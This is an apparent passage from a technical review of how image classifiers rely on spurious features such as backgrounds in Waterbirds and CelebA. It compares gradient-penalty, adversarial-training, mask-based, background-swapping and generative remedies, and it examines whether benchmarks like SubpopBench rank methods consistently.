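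There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the marginal-density penalty controls reliance. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every score leaves the predictions unchanged but can change the penalty.

In the two-class example, let $g$ fall at a rate of 2.6 as the pixel gets brighter.

| Rate of change with the pixel's brightness | Original scores | After adding $g$ to both |
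|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | 3 | 0.4 |
| $S_2$ | −1 | −3.6 |
| $S_1 - S_2$, which determines the prediction | 4 | 4 |
| **Size of the penalised gradient** | | |
| Marginal-density penalty | 2.6 | 0 |
| Class-score penalty (true class 1) | 3 | 0.4 |
| Loss-gradient penalty (true class 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The pixel affects the prediction as much as before, but the marginal-density penalty is now zero. The class-score penalty also falls. The loss-gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez stays the same, because the loss depends only on the predicted probabilities.

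The same trick works for every classifier and every image. Choose $g(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}$, which turns each score into the logarithm of the predicted probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so

$$\log\sum_c e^{\log p_c(x)} = \log 1 = 0$$

and the gradient of a constant is zero. A classifier that reads only the background of a Waterbirds image can therefore have a penalty of exactly zero. If a network could represent any function, it could always satisfy the penalty by shifting its scores, whatever features it used.

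Real networks can come close to this. Let $m = S_1 - S_2$. One network might compute the scores as $m/2$ and $-m/2$, and another as $-\max(0, -m)$ and $-\max(0, m)$. The difference is $m$ in both, so they make identical predictions. When $m = 4$, the penalised gradient is 0.48 times the gradient of $m$ in the first network but only 0.018 times in the second. The second network needs just two ordinary hidden units before its output layer.

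So any effect on reliance must come from the architecture and the course of training. If training happened to keep the two scores symmetric, as in the first network, the easiest way to reduce the penalty would be to make $m$ less sensitive to the pixels, which would change the predictions. Something like this happened on BlockMNIST, where the penalised MLP was less accurate on clean images and more accurate under attack. Shifting the scores alone would have changed neither accuracy. It's still unclear how much of the reduction in leakage came from changed predictions and how much from shifted scores. Converting the trained networks' scores to log-probabilities and measuring leakage again would settle this.

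### What this means for gradient maps

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already used the same shift to question gradient maps. The gradient of a class score splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_x S_c = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x S_k \;-\; \nabla_x \ell_c$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the loss if $c$ is the true class. The first part is the quantity that the marginal-density penalty shrinks, and adding the same function to every score can change it arbitrarily. The second part depends only on the predictions. A map of the class score can therefore change completely while the predictions stay the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. Altering the network without changing its predictions badly distorted heatmaps based on class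 scores but left those based on probabilities unchanged.

Ordinary training doesn't determine the shift either. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that nothing in this training makes a network relate the shift to what an image shows. The maps of ordinary networks often look sensible anyway, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the class scores happen to describe, to some extent, what images of each class look like.

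They tested this by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network with score matching, so that its scores would describe the images better, and another with the opposite objective, so that its scores would describe them worse. They then adjusted random inputs to raise one class's score and checked whether a separate classifier recognised that class. It did for 59% of the inputs from the ordinary network, 73% with score matching and 16% with the opposite objective. Penalising the gradient's length gave 80%, even though this doesn't explicitly train the scores to describe images.

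The gradient maps of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks also looked cleaner. They were better than the ordinary network's own gradient maps at finding pixels that the ordinary network didn't need. A map can evidently be useful because it reflects the structure of the images, even when it comes from a different network, so clean maps are weak evidence that a penalty has changed what its network relies on.

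Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding maps of class scores where possible. Using the loss gradient instead removes the problem of shifted scores, but they show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can still change its gradient a great deal while hardly changing its value.

### When adversarial training increases reliance on the background

Adversarial training avoids the problem of shifted scores because it changes the image and checks the loss. It limits how sensitive the predictions are to these changes, but this doesn't necessarily make the model rely on the core feature.

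*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses a linear model. The effect of an attack depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the overall length of the change, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the largest change to any one input coordinate.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal the label in the training data. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one fits the data perfectly, and so does a model that puts 0.5 on each. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ can shift the first model's output by $\epsilon$, but the second model's by only $0.71\epsilon$, because the attacker has to split the perturbation between two features. Adversarial training therefore favors the model that uses the spurious feature.

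An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change both features by the full $\epsilon$, so the two models are equally vulnerable. But if the spurious feature is larger, say three times the label, a model can use it with a weight of 1/3, and the attack shifts the output by only $\epsilon/3$. Adversarial training then favours the spurious feature again.

Adversarial training can reduce leakage in the attribution map on BlockMNIST without stopping a network from relying on the background in Waterbirds, because the background predicts the label in training and the null block doesn't. A network can become insensitive to the null block without losing accuracy, but using the background can make its predictions harder to attack.

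Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They measured the BG-gap, the accuracy lost when a background from a random class replaces one from the object's own class. The gap was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the $\ell_2$ networks and five of the $\ell_\infty$ networks. A ResNet-50 trained against large $\ell_2$ attacks lost 18.9% of the accuracy it had with same-class backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

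For Waterbirds, the researchers kept the networks' features fixed and trained only a new last layer. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did. Part of this difference could come from recognizing birds less well, because adversarially trained networks are generally less accurate. The researchers didn't train on attacked Waterbirds images, so the result is about features learned from ImageNet.

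To account for the adversarially trained networks' lower accuracy, they used two other sets of test images. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise or blur to the whole image, the networks did about as well as their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, they did worse than predicted. This suggests that the networks rely on context, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the objects' rotation.

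More recent theory indicates that robustness training can either reduce or increase spurious reliance. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers on simulated data, varying the strength of the correlation and how easily each feature's two values can be separated. When the correlation was moderate, small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature across a wide range of conditions. When it was very strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate. If the spurious feature was easier, both types of attack in the study could increase reliance on it.

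An $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts the same amount from every feature. If the average core signal is 2 and the average spurious signal is 1, an attack of 0.5 removes a quarter of the core signal and half of the spurious one. If the sizes are swapped, the core signal loses the larger share. Waterbirds looks like this unfavourable case, because the correlation is 95% and the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird. But Wang and colleagues tested only simulated data and acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images.

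This suggests that a remedy needs some information about which feature is spurious. *BiasFlow* (2026) adds a penalty that constrains the average positions of groups of images in the network's feature space. The penalty requires the spurious attribute's label for the training images. Adding the penalty to Group DRO gave its largest gains on a variant of CelebA (12.5 points) and on UrbanCars (13.3 points), where the spurious features come from a car's surroundings. Because the method uses these labels, the gains don't show that smoothness alone is enough.

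Another option is to edit a trained network using a few corrected examples. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* reports that ten such examples were enough to substantially reduce a ResNet-34's dependence on the Waterbirds background. Choosing the examples also requires knowing what to correct.

### Distractor erasure tuning

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, use robustness for a different purpose: to produce maps that show which parts of an image can be removed without affecting the prediction. Blanking out a region may change an ordinary network's prediction just because the image looks unfamiliar, so they tune the network to keep its prediction stable when unimportant regions are blanked out.

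They first define what the correct map would be. A mask $m(x)$ keeps some pixels of image $x$, the signal, and removes the rest, the distractor. The mask must satisfy three conditions:

1. The signal predicts the label as well as the whole image does: $p(y \mid \text{signal}) = p(y \mid x)$.
2. The distractor says nothing about the label: $p(y \mid \text{distractor}) = p(y)$.
3. No smaller mask satisfies both conditions.

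In BlockMNIST, the digit is the signal and the null block is the distractor. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label, so it fails the second condition for a distractor and is part of the signal. Bhalla and colleagues explicitly count a correlated background, such as sand behind a camel, as signal. Under this definition, "signal" means whatever predicts the label in the dataset, including spurious features. It also includes suppressors, because removing one makes the rest of the image less informative.

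Their method, distractor erasure tuning (DiET), has to find the masks and tune the network at the same time. It alternates between the two:

1. Start with a copy of the original network and a mask for each image that keeps every pixel.
2. Hold the network fixed and shrink the masks, while keeping the output for the masked image close to the output for the whole image. A uniform colour near the dataset's average fills the removed areas.
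3. Round each mask so that every pixel is either kept or removed.
4. Hold the masks fixed and tune the network so that it gives the same output with and without the removed pixels. Its output for the whole image must also stay close to the original network's.
5. Repeat with smaller masks.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the masks on two datasets where they knew which pixels should count as signal. Hard MNIST places a digit on a coloured background with smaller digits and noise around it. For the other dataset, they added a faint patch of noise to every normal chest X-ray but not to those showing pneumonia. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which shows that it used only the patch.

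The table gives the overlap between each map and the correct pixels, calculated as the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either. FullGrad is an attribution method that combines gradients from several layers.

| Map | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray with patch |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

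DiET's advantage is much larger on the X-rays, where the signal is a small patch. The researchers also trained networks to produce misleading gradient maps without losing accuracy. On these networks, DiET's overlap was 0.454 on Hard MNIST and 0.631 on the X-rays, while the input gradient's fell almost to zero on both. The argument about shifted scores shows that this kind of manipulation is possible. It affects DiET less because DiET's masks depend on the network's outputs instead of the gradient at one point.

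For CelebA, they trained a network to distinguish dark, blonde and grey hair, using images in which glasses tended to accompany dark hair. DiET's masks kept the glasses for the dark-haired class and the hair for the blonde class. For grey hair they also kept wrinkles and bow ties, which the researchers hadn't planted. Removing the 80% of pixels that DiET ranked least important left accuracy at 96%, while removing the 80% it ranked most important reduced accuracy to 34%, about chance for three equally common classes.

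DiET makes the map more faithful but does not remove the shortcut. The fourth step trains the tuned network to reproduce the original network's predictions, including any that depend on glasses or a noise patch. The two networks agreed on at least 99.5% of the original images in all three datasets. A developer could use the mask to discover that a classifier relies on the patch, but would need another method to remove that reliance.

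High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two networks use the same features. If dark hair and glasses usually appear together, a network that relies on hair color and one that relies on glasses will agree on most images. The tuning could therefore shift the network from one feature to the other with little effect on agreement, and the mask would then describe the tuned copy better than the original. Comparing the two networks' predictions on dark-haired people without glasses, and on blonde people with them, would reveal such a shift.

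The theory behind DiET also doesn't cover Waterbirds. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier of the right kind recovers the correct masks, but only if the signal isn't redundant, meaning that dropping the second condition wouldn't allow a smaller mask. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so a mask without the background satisfies the first condition. An ideal classifier could therefore ignore the background, and its mask would cover less than the "signal" that the definition requires. When a shortcut duplicates information in the core feature, the definition describes what the dataset makes available, and the network has to be tested to find out which part it uses.

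## Can marked regions or edited images make a model attend to the object?

Robustness training treats the bird and the background alike. Someone who knows that the background is irrelevant can mark it in the training images and penalise the network for using it. They can also edit the images so that the background no longer predicts the label.

### Penalising gradients in marked regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give each training image a mask $A$, which is 1 at pixels that shouldn't affect the prediction and 0 elsewhere. They then penalise the gradient at the marked pixels:

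$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \sum_d \Big(A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k(x)\Big)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. They shrink the gradients in irrelevant regions because nobody knows in advance how large those in relevant regions should be. The penalty depends only on the probabilities, so a network can't reduce it by adding the same function to every class score, as it could with the marginal-density penalty.

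A small example represents a Waterbirds image by two numbers, $b$ for the bird and $g$ for the background. $b$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $g$ is 1 for water and −1 for land. The network predicts "waterbird" when its score $m$ is positive. If $p$ is the probability of "waterbird", the penalised derivative is $(1 - 2p)\,\partial m/\partial g$. The function $h(g)$ in the last row is 1 when $g$ is above 0.5, −1 when $g$ is below −0.5, and linear in between.

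| Network's score $m$ | Loss, waterbird on water | Penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) | Score, waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4b$ (bird only) | 0.018 | 0 | 4 |
| $2b + 2g$ (both) | 0.018 | 3.7 | 0 |
| $4h(g)$ | 0.018 | 0 | −4 |

On images with matching backgrounds, ordinary training does not favor any of these networks over the others. Adding the penalty, even with $\lambda = 0.01$, triples the second network's total loss to 0.055.

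Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, in which each digit has a small grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the square's shade reveals the digit, but in the test images the shade is random. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the same network on plain MNIST.

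Marking only some of the images may be enough. In a toy dataset of 5 × 5 pictures, two rules predicted the class: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising it for using the corners made it learn the other rule. This required marking about 5% of the images, or 50 images if every training batch included some of them.

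Choosing $\lambda$ is harder, because a network that uses the shortcut would score well on a validation set with the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about the same size.

### When the map changes but the rule doesn't

The last network in the table uses only the background, yet its penalty is zero. Its score is flat around $g = 1$ and $g = -1$, the only values in the training data, so its gradient map is dark over the background. Replacing the water with land still reverses the prediction. A real network could also rely on the background with almost no penalty if small changes to any training background barely affected its output. Ross and colleagues note that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary.

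It's unclear how often the penalty changes the rule a model uses. It did on Decoy MNIST, since accuracy recovered on images with random shades. On Waterbirds, the gradient penalty used by Chang and colleagues improved the maps but lowered accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, though perhaps only because the network became worse at recognising birds.

To test whether the penalty made the network attend to the bird, researchers can keep each bird fixed, swap its background for one typical of the other class, and count how many predictions change. If as many change for the penalised network as for the ordinary one, the penalty has altered only the gradient map. Redrawing that map can't answer the question, because training directly optimised it.

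### Finding the region without marking it

Ross and colleagues also describe a version for when the shortcut is unknown. They train a network, mark the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, train a second network under that penalty, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on plain MNIST.

*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) trains the two networks at the same time. The first trains normally, and an extra loss term pushes the second network's gradients towards the opposite of the first's. This term is lowest when the gradients are equally strong and have opposite signs, so on its own it would reward the second network for treating the shortcut as evidence against the class it usually indicates. The classification loss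 counteracts this, so the second network may end up making little use of the shortcut.

They checked the predictions as well as the maps. After training on digits with the label encoded in one corner, an ordinary network scored 85% on digits without the code, and the second network scored 95%. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they retrained only the last layer and compared gradients with respect to its features instead of the pixels. Worst-group accuracy reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, but they chose the settings by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels.

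A word can also replace the hand-drawn mask. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, use CLIP to find the object:

1. Give CLIP a training image and the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird".
2. Use Grad-CAM to map which parts of the image make it match each phrase, and average the two maps.
3. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 with a penalty on its input gradients, weighted by how little each pixel matched.

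The phrases don't mention backgrounds or the two kinds of bird, and CLIP isn't needed after training. On standard Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with the best alternative tested, which gave the rarer class more weight. When every training background matched its bird, the lead over the best alternative grew to 15 points.

With that perfect correlation, the training images are consistent with either task, recognising birds or recognising backgrounds. Petryk and colleagues therefore tested whether the wording of the phrases mattered. They kept the training set, changed the phrases to ones such as "a photo of a landscape", and scored the network on recognising backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with ordinary training. The same images and labels can therefore lead to better recognition of birds or of backgrounds, depending on the phrase. Both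 results measure the accuracy of predictions, so they are good evidence that the penalty changed the network's rule as well as the map.

The method depends on CLIP finding the object. Petryk and colleagues show a Waterbirds image in which CLIP doesn't find the bird, and the trained network then fails to ignore the background.

### Editing one layer of a trained network

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* changes a network after training. It needs a few pairs of images, each showing the same picture with and without the spurious feature. The method treats a layer as a lookup table that turns an input pattern, the key $k$, into an output pattern $Wk$. It edits the weights $W$ so that the key from the image with the spurious feature, $k^*$, produces the output of the cleaned image:

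$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the layer's existing keys and helps to protect what the layer does with them, and the method fits the vector $\Lambda$. Some layers are much better places for this edit than others, so the method uses attributions to choose one:

1. Apply integrated gradients along the path from the image with the spurious feature to the cleaned one, scoring the features of every layer. In each layer the scores add up to the same total, the change in the network's output, so the totals can't identify a layer.
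2. Combine each layer's scores with $C^{-1}k^*$, the direction in which the edit can act, and choose the layer where the result is largest.
3. Edit that layer, then measure how much the outputs for the two images still differ and how much overall accuracy has fallen.
4. Choose a layer again and repeat, until the outputs are close enough or the loss of accuracy exceeds a limit.

A poor attribution would do limited damage because the third step checks the network's outputs. The researchers tested the choice of layer by editing each layer separately and ranking the results. The method's first choice was the best layer for eight of the ten ResNets they tried.

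Choosing which layer to edit, with ten cleaned images from Waterbirds, raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 62.9% to 69.2%, while average accuracy stayed at 87.7%. Always editing the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.8%, and ordinary fine-tuning with ten cleaned images gave 63.1%. Choosing the layer therefore helped, but 69.2% is still lower than several of the ERM baselines reported earlier. The comparison with Group DRO is not informative because its score of 63.6% is the same unusually low figure as in the marginal-density experiments.

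In the skin-lesion photographs, such an edit removed almost all of the advantage from the coloured patches but made the network no better at recognising lesions. Accuracy fell from 87.5% to 62.5% on images with patches and barely changed on images without them, going from 61.5% to 61.0%.

### Swapping the backgrounds

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* changes the training images instead of the loss:

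1. Lay a 16 × 16 grid over some training images and mark the squares that contain the bird. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours. At that rate, the whole training set would take about 70 hours.
2. Train a small network, the detector, to predict these squares, and run it on every training image.
3. Cut out the bird with a strict threshold, so that little background comes with it. Cut out the background with a looser one, so that no part of the bird remains, and fill the hole with an image-generating network.
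4. During training, paste each bird onto a random background after rotating, resizing and shifting it.

The method doesn't need background labels. It picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from an image of that class. About 95% of the waterbird images and 5% of the landbird images show water, so every bird has a 50% chance of appearing on water.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the full training set and with the 240 minority images removed. Chang and colleagues also edit images, but they use an exact outline of the bird in every training image.

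| Training | All images | No minority images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, no training on Waterbirds | 70.6% | 70.6% |

When the minority images are removed from the training set, background swapping loses less than a percentage point because it creates its own. Group DRO falls below ERM because it can only balance the two classes. With the full training set, background swapping's advantage over Group DRO is probably smaller than it looks, because Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% using Group DRO with stronger regularisation.

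Qwen3-VL is a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The researchers told it to ignore the background and asked whether each picture showed a landbird or a waterbird. It did much better than ERM trained without minority images but slightly worse than ERM trained with them. Its accuracy dropped significantly when the question didn't mention the background.

The detector can be rough as long as it doesn't miss parts of the bird. Marking every square that touched the bird reduced accuracy only slightly, but marking only squares entirely inside it caused a sharp drop, perhaps because pieces of the original bird stayed in the background. Filling the hole with the background's average colour instead of a generated scene lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

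Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for background swapping, because the method nearly repeats the process that produced the test images. Spawrious is a fairer test, because its dogs and backgrounds were generated together. In the many-to-many tasks, background swapping raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 27 points over ERM. In the easiest one-to-one task, it made almost no difference (88.9% against 89.1%).

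### Generating the rare combinations

SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, generates whole new images and needs no masks. It groups the training images of each class by their CLIP features, assuming that images with the same background will often end up in the same cluster. It then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on prompts that combine the class name with a made-up word for each cluster. With this model, it generates many images from the rare clusters to enlarge the training set, and a smaller set balanced across clusters to retrain the classifier's last layer.

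| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| ERM with images generated from class names alone | 70.5% | 44.1% |
| ERM with images from rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% |
| ERM, then last layer retrained on generated images | 88.6% | 82.6% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the gain comes from retraining the last layer, and the extra training images add only a few points. The fourth row also shows only the best results from three sizes of the generated set. On Waterbirds the other two sizes gave 84.1% and 85.9%, and it would be hard to pick the best size without group labels.

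SAGE can generate more images of rare combinations, but probably not of combinations absent from the training set. Two of its Waterbirds clusters contained just 25 training images each, with birds on mismatched backgrounds. If the training set had no such images, SAGE would have no cluster to generate them from.

### Training on counterfactual images

*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* makes much smaller edits. It starts with a trained network, picks a target class $\tilde{y}$ at random for each image $x$, and looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

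$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\ell(x', \tilde{y}) - \tau\,\hat{q}(x', \tilde{y}) + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_0$$

The first and last terms keep the change small and limit it to few pixels. The second term makes the network predict the target class, and $\hat{q}$ estimates how typical the altered image is of that class. A new network then trains on the altered images with the target classes as labels, even when those labels are wrong for the bird.

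Since the targets are random, only the alterations predict the new label, not the original bird or background. The alterations evidently contain enough information about birds for the new network to classify 86.5% of unaltered test images correctly. Its worst-group accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training. Training on three other kinds of alteration, which didn't have to look typical of the target class, gave worst-group accuracies between 56.6% and 63.0%.

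This result is surprising, but it is weak evidence for a practical remedy. The score of 76.1% is only about one percentage point above the ERM baseline in the background-swapping experiments. It's also unclear why the alterations should favour the bird, because they come from a network that used the background.

### What each method has to know

| Method | What someone must supply | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
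|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | The location of the spurious feature in some training images | Not tested by Ross and colleagues |
| Attribution-guided rectification | The spurious feature, removed from about ten images | 62.9% → 69.2% |
| Background swapping | The location of the object in a few hundred images | 74.9% → 93.0% |
| Language-guided attention | A phrase for the object | 2.9 points above the best alternative |
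| SAGE | Nothing about the feature or the object | 73.2% → 89.5% |
| Counterfactual images | Nothing about the feature or the object | 65.0% → 76.1% |

Naming or marking the object is usually easier than listing everything a network might misuse. It also guards against shortcuts nobody has noticed, as long as they lie outside the object. But it treats all surroundings as irrelevant, which would be a mistake where the surroundings legitimately help identify a small or blurred object.

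The table doesn't show what information the researchers used for tuning. Those who swapped backgrounds chose their settings partly by worst-group validation accuracy. Petryk and colleagues didn't use group labels for validation, but their validation set was balanced across backgrounds.

### Why CelebA is harder

A mask can separate the bird from the background in Waterbirds, but gender in CelebA isn't confined to a separate region. The jaw, make-up, facial hair and hair on the head all give clues to it. If someone marked everything except the hair on the head as irrelevant, a network could still infer gender from its length and style, and marking that hair as well would remove the core feature.

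Petryk and colleagues state this limit, giving the example of classifying a person's age when race is the spurious feature. Their own experiment worked because the label was gender, as it appeared to people who described the photographs, and the misleading cues included the surroundings. Guiding the network towards the person raised the share of women it labelled correctly from 66.8% to 74.2%, although the share of men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%.

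Mitchell and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. Their method recovered most of the lost accuracy when the misleading cue was a code in the corner of a digit image, but when the cue was the colour of the digit itself, accuracy on ordinary digits rose only from 21% to 40%.

Methods that use a network's features instead of image regions are better suited to CelebA. Luo and colleagues checked how well SAGE's clusters matched the spurious feature by counting the images that shared their cluster's most common background or gender. The share was 94% on Waterbirds and 98% on CelebA. Treating each class as one cluster would have given 86% and 58%, so the clusters added far more information on CelebA. Gender is easy to find in CLIP's features, even though it may be spread across the face.

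## What do scores on these benchmarks measure?

Most of the evidence for the remedies in the last three sections is worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Anyone who picks a method by these scores assumes that the ranking will hold on their own data. Bell and colleagues tested whether rankings hold from one benchmark to another by correlating the published worst-group accuracies of 22 methods across benchmarks. The accuracies came from SubpopBench, a library that runs every method on the same datasets under the same rules.

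Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of everyday objects in settings such as grass, water and dim light, were negatively correlated with scores on Waterbirds. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores vary by similar amounts on both benchmarks (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so the disagreement isn't due to all methods scoring about the same on one of them.

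Some of the disagreement could be noise. The NICO++ scores in Bell and colleagues' tables are 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which match 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. Each score averages three training runs, so the worst group may have as few as 15 test images. One image would then change a single run's score by 6.7 points, more than the standard deviation between methods.

The top-scoring method can also change within one benchmark. DFR has the highest published score on Waterbirds, but LISA, which trains on blends of two images, scores highest (87.0%) in Bell and colleagues' own results, for which group labels were always available.

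### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a useful benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

1. **Ordinary training must fail.** A network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing to fix.
2. **Methods must get different scores.** If every method has about the same worst-group accuracy, the benchmark can't show which is better.
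3. **Similar benchmarks must agree.** Two benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. The strength of the correlation between label and spurious feature isn't enough, because a network may be unable to use the correlation. For example, a network that sees only shades of grey can't exploit the colours in Colored MNIST. Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained networks, one with ERM ($M_{\text{ERM}}$) and one with a loss that gives rare groups more weight ($M_{\text{RW}}$). Their statistic $K$ measures how much better the second network predicts the labels $Y$ of the images $X$ in the worst test group:

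$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

If the ERM network gives the correct label of a typical waterbird on land a probability of 0.20 and the reweighted network gives it 0.75, then $K = \ln(0.75/0.20) = \ln 3.75 = 1.32$, the value for Waterbirds. This treats $K$ as an average per image. A total of 1.32 over the roughly 640 test images in that group would mean the two networks were almost identical. The value of 2.39 for CelebA corresponds to a ratio of about 11.

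$K$ changed as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the datasets. It rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds.

To test the third requirement, they plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. The last column below shows how fast the agreement falls as that difference grows, so a higher number is better. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. In Animals vs. Plants, the spurious feature is the continent where the photograph was taken, which is very hard to tell from the picture.

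| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM accuracy between groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy between methods | Fall in agreement per unit of $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
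| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. Animals vs. Plants fails the third, and so does MultiNLI, a text benchmark. Bell and colleagues treat the other image benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, as valid.

SubpopBench has no background labels for the photographs in ImageNetBG, so it uses their nine classes as groups. Comparing classes can't reveal whether a network relies on the background, so the failure of ImageNetBG doesn't mean that networks ignore backgrounds. The photographs are the original ones from Xiao and colleagues, whose networks did rely on backgrounds.

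The validity test also has weaknesses. It sets no clear cut-off, and MetaShift passes the second requirement with a spread only slightly larger than that of ImageNetBG. Part of Waterbirds' high agreement score may be due to Citybirds, which has the same birds and group sizes. $K$ also needs group labels, and it became less reliable when Bell and colleagues introduced errors into them. They used a ResNet-50 for images and a language model for text, and they warn against comparing values between the two because $K$ depends on the network. For a given network, though, $K$ hardly depended on the learning rate or batch size, and using Group DRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values (a correlation of 0.97).

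### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Waterbirds passes these tests despite errors in its labels. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found landbird species labelled as waterbirds, and backgrounds that already contained a bird before another was pasted on. Jo and colleagues identify the three mislabelled species as the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. All three names contain "tern", and terns are on the list of waterbirds, so a text search probably caused the mislabelling.

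The source collection has about 59 photographs per species, so the error affects roughly 180 images, or 7% of the birds labelled as waterbirds. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would therefore score about 93% on waterbirds on land. Several methods score between 90% and 93%, so differences between them may partly reflect how they classify the mislabelled landbirds.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the species labels and removed the pictures with extra birds. ERM then had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, and Group DRO had 89.3%. They compared the 80.8% with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ERM, but the corrections probably explain only part of that increase, because other ERM networks have reached 73% to 75% with the original labels. Jo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same methods with the original and corrected labels. The corrections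 raised Group DRO's score from 90.6% to 94.1% and that of their own hierarchical method from 90.8% to 95.1%.

*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of the species labels in the source collection are wrong, but these errors seem less serious because confusing two kinds of sparrow, for example, doesn't change whether the bird is a landbird.

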